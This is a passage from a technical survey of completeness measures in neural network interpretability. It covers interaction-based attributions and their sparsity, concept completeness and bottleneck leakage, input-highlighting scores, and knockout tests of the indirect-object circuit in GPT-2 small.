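For OR, the sum is 1 when only x is present and 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 when both inputs are present. In general, the sum equals v(S) because I(S) is v(S) minus the interactions of all smaller subsets of S, so adding those interactions back gives v(S).

Additive completeness requires a match only when T contains all the inputs. Universal matching is a far stronger requirement because it requires a match for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of inputs that could be removed. Ren, Li and colleagues measured how well several methods meet it by using each method's scores to predict a network's output under every mask. For a five-layer network trained on census data, the mean squared error was 55.6 with Shapley values, 155.1 with layer-wise relevance propagation and 8.5 × 10⁻¹² with interactions.

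The comparison slightly favors the interactions. The theorem guarantees that their error is zero, so the last figure is rounding error, while a Shapley value is an average over situations and isn't designed to predict each one. But the comparison still shows how inaccurate an attribution can be about removals even when its total is exactly right.

### AND terms, OR terms and a choice between them

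The formula above treats every interaction as an AND, since it counts only when all its members are present. That works badly for long alternatives. Suppose that a classifier recognises sky if any of ten patches is blue. Writing this as a sum of ANDs takes all 1,023 non-empty subsets of the patches, each with an interaction of 1 or −1. Zhang's group therefore added OR interactions, which count when at least one member is present. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either of the two adjectives might be enough to make the verdict negative. The formula for ORs is a mirror image of the other:

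$$I_{\text{or}}(S)=-\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(N\setminus T)$$

where N is the set of all inputs and N∖T is what remains after removing T.

To use both kinds, the analyst splits the output into two parts, v = v_and + v_or, and computes ANDs from one part and ORs from the other. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) proves that the combined model still matches the output under every mask. The model can now have up to 2ⁿ interactions of each kind, which *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) calls too complex for an explanation. The usual remedy is to choose the split that minimizes the sum of the interactions' absolute values, which pushes most of them towards zero.

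XOR can be written as a sum of three AND terms, with a weight of 1 on each input alone and −2 on the two inputs together. If OR terms are also allowed, two terms are enough, an OR with a weight of 1 and an AND with a weight of −1. Both sums match all four outputs exactly, so an exact match doesn't show which to prefer.

Completeness of this kind doesn't make an explanation unique, and in real networks the ambiguity is large. Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs*, ran the search twice on the same BERT model and the same sentence, changing only the starting values, and kept the 100 largest interactions of each kind. Only 21% of the interactions in one run also appeared in the other. Two people could therefore have largely different lists of what influenced the network's output, both short and both accurate on every masked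 version of the sentence.

To solve this, Chen and colleagues analysed two networks trained for the same task and favoured interactions that appear in both, which raised the overlap between the networks. This is a sensible way to choose interactions, but because the procedure favours agreement, the resulting agreement is weak evidence that the interactions were already in the networks.

### When do few interactions matter?

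An explanation with 1,024 terms for a ten-word sentence is no improvement on a table of the 1,024 outputs. Most of the interactions have to be negligible for the theorem to be useful. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, prove that few are large under three conditions:

- No interaction has more than M members, where M is smaller than n.
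- The average output never falls as the number of unmasked inputs rises.
- Masking doesn't reduce the average output too sharply. Going from m unmasked inputs to m′ leaves at least (m′/m)ᵖ of it, for some positive constant p.

The proof works with averages. Let ū(m) be the average output, measured from the baseline, over all masks that keep m inputs. Let A_k be the sum of all interactions with k members. If a random mask keeps m of n inputs, the chance that a given set of k inputs survives is a ratio of two binomial coefficients, so

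$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\binom{m}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,A_k$$

The conditions on the average output keep every ū(m) between ū(1) and mᵖ ū(1). Ren, Gao and colleagues show that this limits each A_k to roughly nᵖ times ū(1), with a small correction to the exponent. An interaction counts as salient if its size exceeds a threshold τ. If positive and negative interactions don't nearly cancel, the number of salient ones can't be much more than A_k divided by τ, which for large n is far below the number of possible sets.

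The cancellation clause is important because a thousand interactions of 1 and a thousand of −1 would add up to zero, so a bound on their total would not limit how many there are.

### What the experiments found

Ren, Gao and colleagues tested the conditions on three language models with 1,000 sentences, treating ten words in each sentence as inputs. They called an interaction salient if it was at least 5% as large as the largest one.

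| Model | Sentences where the average output never fell | Average number of salient interactions, out of 1,024 | Average bound from the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 89.87% | 28.7 | 197.8 |
| LLaMA-7B | 84.52% | 50.5 | 293.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 87.46% | 30.1 | 184.2 |

They also found values of p between about 0.9 and 1.5. With p = 1.5, masking half the inputs leaves at least 35% of the average output.

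The experiments are better evidence of sparsity than the theorem. The theorem's bounds allow between 18% and 29% of all possible interactions, far more than the models had. The condition on size hardly restricts anything either, because M is 9 in the experiments, which rules out only the interaction among all ten words. Sentences that broke the condition on the average output still had few salient interactions, between 43 and 80 on average. Something other than these conditions seems to explain much of the sparsity.

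In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) repeated the test on newer and larger models, including Alibaba's Qwen2.5 at five sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, Microsoft's Phi-4 and several models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They also tested image classifiers and a network that recognises three-dimensional shapes. For the language models, they selected ten words or phrases per prompt, which gives 2,048 possible AND and OR interactions. The average number of salient interactions ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across all the networks and changed little with model size. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs under all masks with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

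They replaced the earlier conditions with two new ones. The average output must rise as more inputs are unmasked, and the gain from unmasking one more must change only gradually. Part of the argument is a simulation rather than a proof. For each setting, they sampled 10,000 sequences of average outputs that met both conditions, computed a bound for each, and reported the 95th percentile of the bounds. They also checked whether interactions of the same size cancel each other. On a scale where 0 means complete cancellation, 96.6% of the samples from language models scored above 0.1, with an average of 0.376.

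Fine-tuned language models give similar results. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for every combination of model and dataset, matching errors were concentrated around zero and only a few interactions were large, although each combination had only 20 samples.

An R² of 0.997 overstates how complete the explanation is, for two reasons. First, the method fits the interactions to the outputs under all 1,024 masks, and the R² measures the fit on those same outputs. It shows that the outputs compress well, to about a tenth as many numbers, but not that a short list of interactions can predict an output that wasn't used in the fit. Second, the explanation covers only selected inputs. For images, Zhang and colleagues divided an early layer into 25 blocks and studied the ten with the highest average activation, leaving the other fifteen unmasked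 throughout. The explanation treats whatever those fifteen blocks do as part of the background, so it is complete only for changes to the chosen ten.

Kang and colleagues, a separate group at Berkeley, avoid both problems with SPEX, which handles about 1,000 inputs at once. They test it on 10,000 random masks per sample. Listing all subsets of 1,000 inputs is impossible, so SPEX chooses its masks with an error-correcting code, which lets it identify the large terms from relatively few outputs. It predicted the outputs of language models up to 20% better than methods that score each input separately. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) introduce a successor that needs about a tenth as many runs of the model. They report that about 200 terms were as accurate as the full fitted model, for film reviews of 256 to 512 words and for captioned images. They also found that large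 interactions usually come with large interactions among their subsets, which makes them easier to find.

This is better evidence that a few combinations of inputs drive a language model's output, because it comes from longer inputs and fresh masks. It is less precise than the results from Zhang's group, however, and what counts as "few" depends on the number of inputs. In *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) put the number of salient interactions among n inputs at the order of nᵖ, with p between 1.5 and 2. For ten inputs, nᵖ is between about 32 and 100. For 1,000 inputs, it is between about 32,000 and a million, which is a tiny fraction of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations but still too many for a person to read.

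### Any function can be matched

Universal matching with all 2ⁿ terms is no evidence that a network contains patterns of any kind, because it holds for any function defined on the ways of masking n inputs. Interactions computed from a table of 1,024 random numbers, one for each way of masking ten inputs, will reproduce the table exactly. Butler and colleagues note that the Fourier transform they use also exists for every such function.

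Trained networks do differ from the random table, because they need few terms and it would need nearly all of them. But Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that interactions aren't sparse when the output contains random noise, or when it depends on whether the number of active inputs is odd or even, which is XOR extended to many inputs. With ten inputs and outputs of 0 and 1, this odd-or-even function would have an interaction for every non-empty subset, and the largest would have a magnitude of 512 even though the output never exceeds 1.

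But the parity example also shows that sparsity depends on how the function is written. The Fourier transform in SPEX builds functions out of parities instead of ANDs, so it can express parity with a constant and a single term. By contrast, a plain AND of two inputs has one interaction but four Fourier terms. A finding that few patterns matter therefore depends partly on the network and partly on the chosen building blocks. Kang and colleagues chose parities because noise builds up in an interaction of k inputs, which combines 2ᵏ outputs. Chen and colleagues calculate that the noise variance grows by a factor of 2ᵏ, which is 1,024 for ten inputs.

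There is some evidence that interactions pick out the right patterns in tests where those patterns are known. Ren, Li and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce functions made of ANDs and ORs, then compared the largest interactions with the terms of the function. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, the interactions scored 0.97 for one type of network and 0.98 for the other, while an older measure of interaction scored 0.87 and 0.90. The test favours the method, since the functions were built from the same kind of terms it detects.

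### The masks and the baseline

Interactions are calculated from the network's outputs on inputs with pieces missing, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this problem with Shapley values, speculating that strange mixtures of input and baseline could produce artefacts. Ren, Gao and colleagues answer that networks often have to deal with partly hidden objects, and that their proof needs sensible behaviour only on average. This is convincing for photographs, but less so for a sentence with nine of its ten phrases blanked out. Each interaction also depends on individual outputs, many of which can be odd even when their average looks smooth.

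Integrated gradients also have this problem. The vector halfway between the zero vector and the vector for "Mary" doesn't represent any word, whereas the image halfway between a black image and a photograph is a darker photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues accept that the zero vector isn't a valid input for a text network, but they defend using it by arguing that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, which makes zero a natural limit of unimportance.

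The choice of baseline can change the explanation even when the function stays the same. If we explain AND at the input (0, 0) against the baseline (1, 1), removing an input means setting it to 1. The interactions then change from (0, 0, 1) to (−1, −1, 1), which is the pattern for OR with the signs reversed. Both sets match the function exactly, but the first suggests that both inputs are needed and the second that either is enough.

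Researchers have proposed several ways to choose the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that has an output near zero and also carries no signal. The second condition matters because a carefully altered picture of a microscope can have a score of zero for "elephant", but using it as the baseline would mix the microscope's features into the attribution. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest asking what one wants to measure differences against, and sometimes using several references. Ren, Li and colleagues let an algorithm adjust the baseline, within narrow limits, until the interactions are as sparse as possible. As they point out, the match to the network's output remains exact whatever the baseline. However, some of the sparsity then comes from the analyst's choices, and since any baseline gives an exact match, the match can't be used to detect a bad one.

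### What the inputs don't reveal about the inside

Interactions describe which combinations of inputs matter to the output, but not the steps between the two. Zhang's group acknowledges in another paper, *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024), that a good match between two models' outputs "cannot fully guarantee" that the models use the same inference patterns. Zhang and colleagues also describe their method as projecting a network's patterns onto the space of interactions, and accept that other representations are possible.

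They nevertheless suggest that interactions could be more fundamental than neurons, because the same interactions recur across cases. For a network that detects eyeglasses in photographs, a list of 100 common interactions among parts of the face covered 83.0% of the salient interactions in a typical picture. For motorbikes in the shape-recognition network, the figure was 68.7%. The networks therefore respond repeatedly to the same combinations, but many different internal mechanisms could produce this behavior.

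Suppose the two identical routes in the network each compute the AND of two words. Deleting one route leaves the output unchanged on every input, so the intact and damaged networks have exactly the same interactions and integrated gradients. This is why Butler and colleagues see their method as a complement to research on internal mechanisms. The formula can also be applied to components other than inputs, and they use their method on attention heads, where masking a component removes part of the network.

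## Does the explanation keep enough information to predict the network's output?

An explanation can describe the steps that interactions leave out by listing a few concepts that the network represents internally, such as grass or a large dark eye in photographs of animals. The list has concept completeness if the concepts' scores are enough to predict the network's output.

### From concept scores back to an answer

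To measure this, Yeh and colleagues cut the network in two at some layer. The part above the cut, h, turns that layer's activations into a probability for each class. A concept is a direction in the space of activations, written as a vector of length 1. The calculation has four steps:

1. Multiply the activations by each concept vector (an inner product) to get one score per concept. Set scores below a threshold to zero and rescale the list of scores to length 1.
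2. Train a map, g, that turns the scores back into a full set of activations.
3. Run h on those activations and count how often the top class is the correct one.
4. Rescale this accuracy so that guessing gets 0 and the original network gets 1.

Written as a formula, the completeness of the concepts c₁ to cₘ is

$$\eta=\frac{\sup_g P\left[\,y=\arg\max h(g(v_c(x)))\,\right]-a_r}{P\left[\,y=\arg\max f(x)\,\right]-a_r}$$

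where v_c(x) is the list of scores, y the correct class, f the whole network and a_r the accuracy of guessing. The supremum means that the best possible map counts.

For example, a layer might have three activations and the two concept vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). An input with activations (0.6, 0.8, 0) gets the scores 0.6 and 0.8. Another input, with activations (0.48, 0.64, 0.6), gets 0.48 and 0.64, which also become 0.6 and 0.8 after rescaling. Because the rescaled scores are the same, h has to give both inputs the same answer. If the network uses the third activation to distinguish hares from rabbits, predictions from the concepts alone will be wrong for one of these two inputs. If there are ten equally common classes, and the full network is right 90% of the time while the concepts alone are right 70% of the time, the completeness of the concepts is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75.

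A long list of relevant concepts can still have a completeness of zero. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that computes the XOR of m concepts, each present half the time. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can predict the output no better than by guessing.

However, the formula compares the answers with the correct class, not with the network's output. If some direction in GPT-2 small encodes which name has occurred only once, predictions from that concept alone would favor "Mary" over "John" every time, while the network does so 99.3% of the time. The concept's completeness would be (1 − 0.5) / (0.993 − 0.5), or about 1.01, even though it can't explain any of the network's mistakes.

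### Dividing the score among the concepts

ConceptSHAP, from the same paper, scores each concept by its Shapley value, calculated from completeness instead of the network's output. If the output is the XOR of two concepts, each concept alone has a completeness of 0 and the pair has a completeness of 1, so each concept scores 1/2. The scores add up to the completeness of the whole list of concepts, just as the scores in an attribution add up to the output.

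Yeh and colleagues also trained concept vectors for high completeness, with an extra term that favours concepts whose closest image patches resemble them. They tested the method on artificial images of coloured shapes, in which only five of 15 shapes determined the labels. For each method compared, only eight people looked at the patches closest to each concept and named the shape the patches had in common. Participants found all five shapes with the new method, 3.9 on average with principal components and 3.0 with ACE, an earlier method that clusters pieces of images.

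On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the method found 53 concepts in the image classifier Inception-V3. One of them was grass, which mattered for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats. On film reviews, four concepts had a completeness of 0.97 for a small network that labels reviews positive or negative. That score is less impressive than it sounds because, with only two classes, a single direction that encodes how positive the review is would be nearly enough to predict the label, while explaining very little.

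### When the map does the work

The learned map g can add computation that isn't part of the explanation. Suppose a layer has three activations, x, y and x XOR y, and the rest of the network uses only the third. If g is a small neural network, the concepts x and y get a completeness of 1, because g can compute the XOR from them. If g has to be linear, it can get at most three of the four cases right, and the completeness falls to (0.75 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.5. Yeh and colleagues allow both kinds of map, and used a small network with 500 hidden units in their experiments.

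They restrict the map in one way, by requiring it to produce activations for the original network's upper part, h, instead of predicting the class directly. They argue that this makes the score depend on the network's own parameters, but the dependence is weak because a flexible map can determine the class itself and then produce whatever activations make h predict it.

Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, tested whether worse explanations get worse scores. They used an image classifier whose last layer is linear. Their perfect explanation was that layer's own weights, split into one direction per class and an importance for each direction. They then replaced the importances with random numbers, and then the directions too. The table shows how often the answer reconstructed from each explanation had the same top class as the network's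 output.

| Explanation | Learned map, as in Yeh and colleagues | Linear sum (SURF) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% |
| Right directions, random importances | 9.0% | 97.5% |
| Random directions and importances | 97.6% | 1.3% |

The 9.0% probably means the map trained badly, not that the definition is wrong. The perfect explanation's scores determine every logit, so a map that recovers the answers should exist. The 97.6% is a worse problem for the definition because it means meaningless concepts can get a nearly perfect score.

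Random concepts can score well if there are enough of them, because together they can preserve all the information in a layer. In three-dimensional space, for example, a point's coordinates along three random directions almost always determine its position exactly. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves a version of this for classifiers. If a linear rule can separate the classes in a layer with d dimensions, a linear rule can very probably still separate them using a number of random concepts proportional to d. A high score is therefore much better evidence for a short list of concepts than for a long one.

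Kumar and Ahuja's remedy, SURF, replaces the learned map with a sum that a reader could do by hand. To predict a class's logit, it multiplies each concept's score by its importance for that class and adds the results. This takes about 200 arithmetic operations, compared with 205 million for the learned map. SURF also compares the probabilities of all the classes, because checking only the top class can miss large errors. With the right directions but random importances, the explanation still picked the network's top class 97.5% of the time but got most of the probabilities badly wrong.

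They then scored seven methods that find concepts automatically, with five concepts per class. The best on the main image task was a sparse autoencoder, a standard auxiliary network for learning features. It agreed with the network's top class 99.2% of the time, but matching the network's probabilities would require moving 19.5% of the total between classes. ConceptSHAP's concepts agreed on the top class only 6.3% of the time. That comparison seems a little harsh, since ConceptSHAP's importances are shares of accuracy and weren't designed as weights in a sum. SURF also works only at a network's last layer, where the remaining computation is linear. At an earlier layer, scoring with a linear sum would penalize a correct explanation whenever the network combined its concepts in some other way.

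### Neurons against principal components

Even with a simple map, good predictions don't show that the network uses the information. If most rabbits in the photographs sit on grass, the grass score will help predict "rabbit" whether or not the later layers use information about grass.

Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, separately measured how much information a set of directions holds and how much the network depends on it. They compared two ways of describing the activations of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, using either individual neurons or principal components. Principal components are weighted mixtures of neurons, ordered so that the first captures as much of the variation in the activations as any single direction can, and each later one captures as much as possible of what remains.

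Their first measure of completeness is the share of variance that the top directions explain. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, reaching 80% takes 42 principal components or 2,782 neurons. Principal components were certain to need fewer directions, because they are by definition the directions that capture the most variance. But the large gap does show how widely AlexNet spreads its information across neurons. An explanation that covered only the 42 most variable neurons would leave out nearly all of the layer's variation.

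For the second measure, Dey and colleagues ablated directions one after another, starting with the most variable, and recorded the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In most layers, accuracy fell faster when they ablated principal components than neurons. This is better evidence than the first measure, since a direction can vary a lot without affecting the network's output. But the comparison is still uneven, because each of the top components carries much more of the variance than a neuron does, so removing it disturbs the layer more.

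They also tested whether people could make sense of the directions. For each direction, they chose image patches at regular steps from its low end to its high end. Twenty-two participants saw these patches once in order and once shuffled, and had to pick the ordered version. In every layer, participants did better on average with principal components. Picking the ordered version shows that a person can see a gradual change in the images, which is easier than naming the change or using it to predict an answer.

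An older experiment suggests that individual neurons are more meaningful than Dey and colleagues' results alone would imply. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted how many different visual concepts matched some unit in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and found 80% fewer after rotating the activations at random. Completeness can't explain the difference, because a rotation loses no information, so the full set of rotated directions predicts the output exactly as well as the neurons do. This doesn't contradict Dey and colleagues, since principal components aren't random directions.

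### Keeping the words and removing them

Researchers can ask the same two questions about an explanation that highlights words in the input: are the highlighted words enough for the network's answer, and does the answer depend on them? DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark made of seven collections of texts, turned these questions into two scores. If m(x) is the probability that the network gives its chosen class on the full text x, and r is the set of highlighted words, then

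$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

where x∖r is the text without the highlighted words. Low sufficiency scores are good, because they mean that the highlighted words alone leave the network almost as confident as the whole text. High comprehensiveness scores are good, because they mean that the network loses confidence without those words.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness detect different omissions. In "This movie is boring and disappointing", either adjective may be enough for a negative verdict. If so, an explanation that highlights only "boring" has a perfect sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0, which is poor, because "disappointing" keeps the verdict negative. If a verdict instead requires two words together, as with a logical AND, and the explanation highlights only one, removing that word destroys the verdict. Comprehensiveness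 is then as high as it can be, and only the poor sufficiency shows that something is missing.

Both scores can be perfect when the effects of the omitted words cancel out. Suppose "superb" makes a review positive, while "slow" and "gripping" change the network's confidence by equal amounts in opposite directions. Highlighting only "superb" gets perfect scores, but removing just "slow" or just "gripping" would change the network's confidence.

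For methods that give every word a score, DeYoung and colleagues average over highlights of different sizes, from the top 1% of the words to the top 50%. They also report results for random scores. The results below cover three of the seven collections, using LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and the network's attention weights.

| Collection | Scores from | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
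|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| | Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| | Random | 0.058 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | LIME | 0.212 | 0.014 |
| | Attention | 0.037 | 0.122 |
| | Random | 0.034 | 0.122 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | LIME | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| | Attention | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| | Random | 0.081 | 0.487 |

On fact checking, the words with the most attention predicted the network's output hardly better than random words did. LIME did much better in all three collections, but its scores are hard to interpret without the random baseline. Its sufficiency of 0.389 on sentence pairs looks poor partly because these texts average only 16 tokens, so the smallest highlights contain a word or less.

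Similar tests now exist for concepts. *FACE* (2025) removes concepts in order of importance and measures how much accuracy falls, then adds them back and measures how quickly it recovers. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps or removes the most important concepts and compares the effect with doing the same to an equal number of random ones. The random concepts are a good control because they are drawn from those that also favoured the prediction.

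Kumar and Ahuja distrust all tests of this kind. Setting a concept to zero may not remove it completely, or may disturb other concepts too. As with masked inputs, accuracy could also fall because the altered activations are unusual, not because the concept is missing. Removing a random concept as a control helps only if it makes the activations equally unusual. Predicting the output from intact activations avoids this problem, but can't show what the network uses. The corresponding tests on circuits also depend on removal.

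### Networks that have to use their concepts

Another approach is to build the network so that, in principle, it can use only the concepts in the explanation. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have labelled, such as "has stripes", and then predicts the class from those concepts alone.

In practice, information missing from the concept list can still get through. Suppose the model's score for "has stripes" is 0.91 for tigers and 0.97 for zebras. Both round to "yes", but the part that predicts the class can use the difference to separate the two animals. Researchers call this leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes it to incomplete concept lists, in which the labelled concepts don't fully determine the class, as is usually the case with real data. Because training rewards accuracy, the model encodes the missing information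 in the scores of the concepts it has. An incomplete list then looks complete if one checks only the accuracy.

There are several ways to detect or prevent this:

- Some models round each concept prediction to yes or no before predicting the class, which closes the channel in the tiger example.
- *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concept labels among the training examples and retrains the model. The labels now carry no information about the image or the class, so any accuracy above chance has to come from leakage. A well-known design that works without human labels leaked strongly in the paper's tests.
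- *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares how much information the predicted concepts and the true concepts carry about the class. The average excess was 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck model and 0.108 for a probabilistic one.

A fourth model in that comparison, ECBM, had an excess of only 0.002. But it predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts, so it can predict accurately without extra information in its concept scores. A low leakage score is reassuring only if the model's predictions depend on its concepts.

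Some designers accept that their list of concepts will be incomplete and give the model a second channel for everything else. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes such bypasses as a pragmatic answer to missing concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives two conditions under which the extra channel can be harmless: it must hold all the task information that the concepts lack, and the information about each known concept must stay in that concept's own score. This seems less misleading than a leaking bottleneck because it keeps the unexplained information separate, although nobody can read that information. Error nodes in feature graphs have a similar role.

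An explanation can account for a network's entire output and still use concepts that people find hard to understand. *FaCT* (2025) presents an image classifier in which the contributions of concepts from a sparse autoencoder account for every logit, but users gave some of those concepts low scores for interpretability.

### Can a reader make the prediction?

In all of these tests, a program does the predicting. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the standard of Gilpin and colleagues, who wanted explanations that let someone anticipate what a network will do. It used a language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, in place of a person. The language model received a description of each important concept, such as the five words that activate it most, and the concept's importance for each class. It then had to guess how a text classifier would label new texts.

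Across 24,560 combinations of classifiers, texts and settings, the most helpful concepts came from non-negative matrix factorization, which builds activations by only adding parts, never subtracting them. Sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis tied for second. Principal components did worse than no explanation, and also worse than the classifier's individual activations, the reverse of what Dey and colleagues found for images. Poché and colleagues suggest that principal components pack the information into too few dimensions, whereas a reader needs concepts that are each active in only a few texts. Singular value decomposition, a closely related method, came last even though it scored higher than more useful methods on several standard measures.

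The explanations clearly helped only when the experimenters replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_0". With real names, the language model could predict most answers from the text and seems not to have used the concepts. Poché and colleagues also warn that nobody has shown that people would rank the methods in the same order.

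## Does the circuit behave like the network when parts of both are removed?

An explanation may predict what an intact network will do but not what it will do after losing a part. A circuit should help with both predictions, because it consists of the parts thought to produce the behavior. Wang and colleagues based their definition of completeness on predicting the effects of removing parts, after a knockout in GPT-2 small had a result they didn't expect.

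### The heads behind "Mary"

They generated sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, and worked backwards from the output to find the attention heads that make the network prefer the right name. To measure a head's direct effect, they replaced its output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and blocked the change from passing through any other head. They then used the same method to find the heads that influence those heads. The circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

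| Class | Heads | Role in the sentence about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Notice at the second "John" that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction heads | 4 | Supply the same information by another route, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
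| Name movers | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Copy the name when the name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. This happened even though the name movers seem central to the mechanism. If one of them attends fully to a name, that name is among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues added eight of the replacement heads to the circuit as backups. They suspect the network became robust in this way because of dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random.

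### The same removal on both sides

Wang and colleagues write F(C) for the average logit difference of a circuit C and F(M) for that of the whole network M. For their circuit, F(C) is within 0.46 of F(M), which is 3.56, making the circuit 87% faithful.

Knockout completeness requires the two to stay close when experimenters remove any subset K of the circuit from both. The remaining gap is the incompleteness score, and it should be small for every K:

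$$\left|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)\right|$$

For example, if K is the set of name movers, the network still works without K because of the backups. A circuit that lacks the backups stops working when K is removed, and this difference shows that the circuit is incomplete.

The test covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left every MLP running in both the circuit and the network, so the test cannot detect an MLP missing from the explanation, whatever K is. The MLPs do matter, since knocking out all but the first lowers the logit difference to −1.1.

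A circuit of 26 heads has 2²⁶ subsets, or about 67 million. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes completeness as the closest proxy for whether a circuit and a network run the same algorithm, but falls back on faithfulness because completeness is computationally intractable. Wang and colleagues sampled subsets in three ways:

- They drew ten subsets at random.
- They removed each class of heads as a whole.
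- They ran a greedy search that builds K one head at a time. At each step it considers ten random heads that are still in the circuit and removes the one with the largest effect.

The greedy search found gaps of up to 3.09, whereas the first two methods found only small gaps, which suggested that the circuit was complete. A gap of 3.09 is 87% of the network's preference for the right name, and it changes the odds of "Mary" over "John" by a factor of about 22. The 87% matches the faithfulness figure only by coincidence.

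One of the sets that produced these large gaps contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Wang and colleagues found such mixtures hard to interpret, so the search shows that the circuit is incomplete but not what it lacks. The worst gap could also be larger than 3.09, because a greedy search doesn't check every subset. The paper's main text describes the search as maximising the gap, but the pseudocode instead picks the head whose removal most changes the circuit's own score.

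A naive circuit of only 13 heads serves as a comparison. It leaves out the backups, the negative name movers and a few other heads, yet its logit difference is within 0.1 of the network's, closer than the full circuit's. The effects of these omissions probably cancel out, since removing the two negative name movers from the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, while removing heads of most other classes lowers it.

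The milder tests, which remove random subsets or whole classes of components, were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, because the network kept working after removals that broke the circuit. The greedy search, however, found similarly large gaps for the naive circuit and for the one that includes the backups. The worst-case gap is therefore a poor measure of progress, because adding the backups barely changes it.

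### The cheap tests at either end

Two choices of K, the set of components removed from both the circuit and the network, need no search. If K is empty, nothing is removed and the gap between the two measures faithfulness. If K is the whole circuit, the circuit has no components left and the network keeps only those outside the circuit. This case is called the complement test, and its gap measures how much of the behaviour survives when the circuit is ablated.

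Many later researchers have used the complement test in place of the full definition. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, do so on the grounds that sampling too few subsets can give unreliable results. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, apply the normalised formula for faithfulness to the complement:

$$\text{complement score}=\frac{F(M\setminus C)-F(\varnothing)}{F(M)-F(\varnothing)}$$

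Suppose the logit difference is 3.6 for the network, 0.1 with everything ablated and 0.45 with only the circuit ablated. The score is then (0.45 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 0.1, close to the perfect score of 0.

Marks and colleagues applied both tests to subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model, with circuits built from learned features. Circuits of fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, but ablating only a few of those nodes eliminated it. This is unsurprising, because a chain of steps fails when any one step fails. A handful of well-chosen nodes can therefore get an excellent complement score while being far from able to do the task, so a good complement score is weak evidence for a circuit unless the circuit is also faithful.

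Chen and colleagues give a reason to use the two tests together. They describe circuits as combinations of AND gates, OR gates and gates that add their inputs. To be faithful, a circuit needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of an OR gate, because one is enough to switch it on. To pass the complement test, a circuit needs every input of an OR gate, because any input left in the network would keep the gate on, but only one input of an AND gate, because removing one switches it off. Both tests require every input of an adding gate. A circuit that passes both must therefore contain every input of every gate.

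The argument assumes that each gate feeds directly into the output. Chen and colleagues make this assumption for convenience, and the conclusion can fail when one gate feeds another.

### A missing part that both tests overlook

Suppose a network gives the right answer only if component A works and at least one of B and D works, written A AND (B OR D). A might detect the repeated name, while B copies the other name and D backs up B. Someone proposes a circuit containing only A and B.

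| Removed from both | Network's output | Circuit's output | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row is the faithfulness test and the last is the complement test. The circuit passes both perfectly, since it does the whole task alone and the network loses the behaviour without it. But when B is removed from both, the network still works and the circuit fails. The complement test doesn't detect D's role because ablating the circuit also removes A, which D needs to have any effect.

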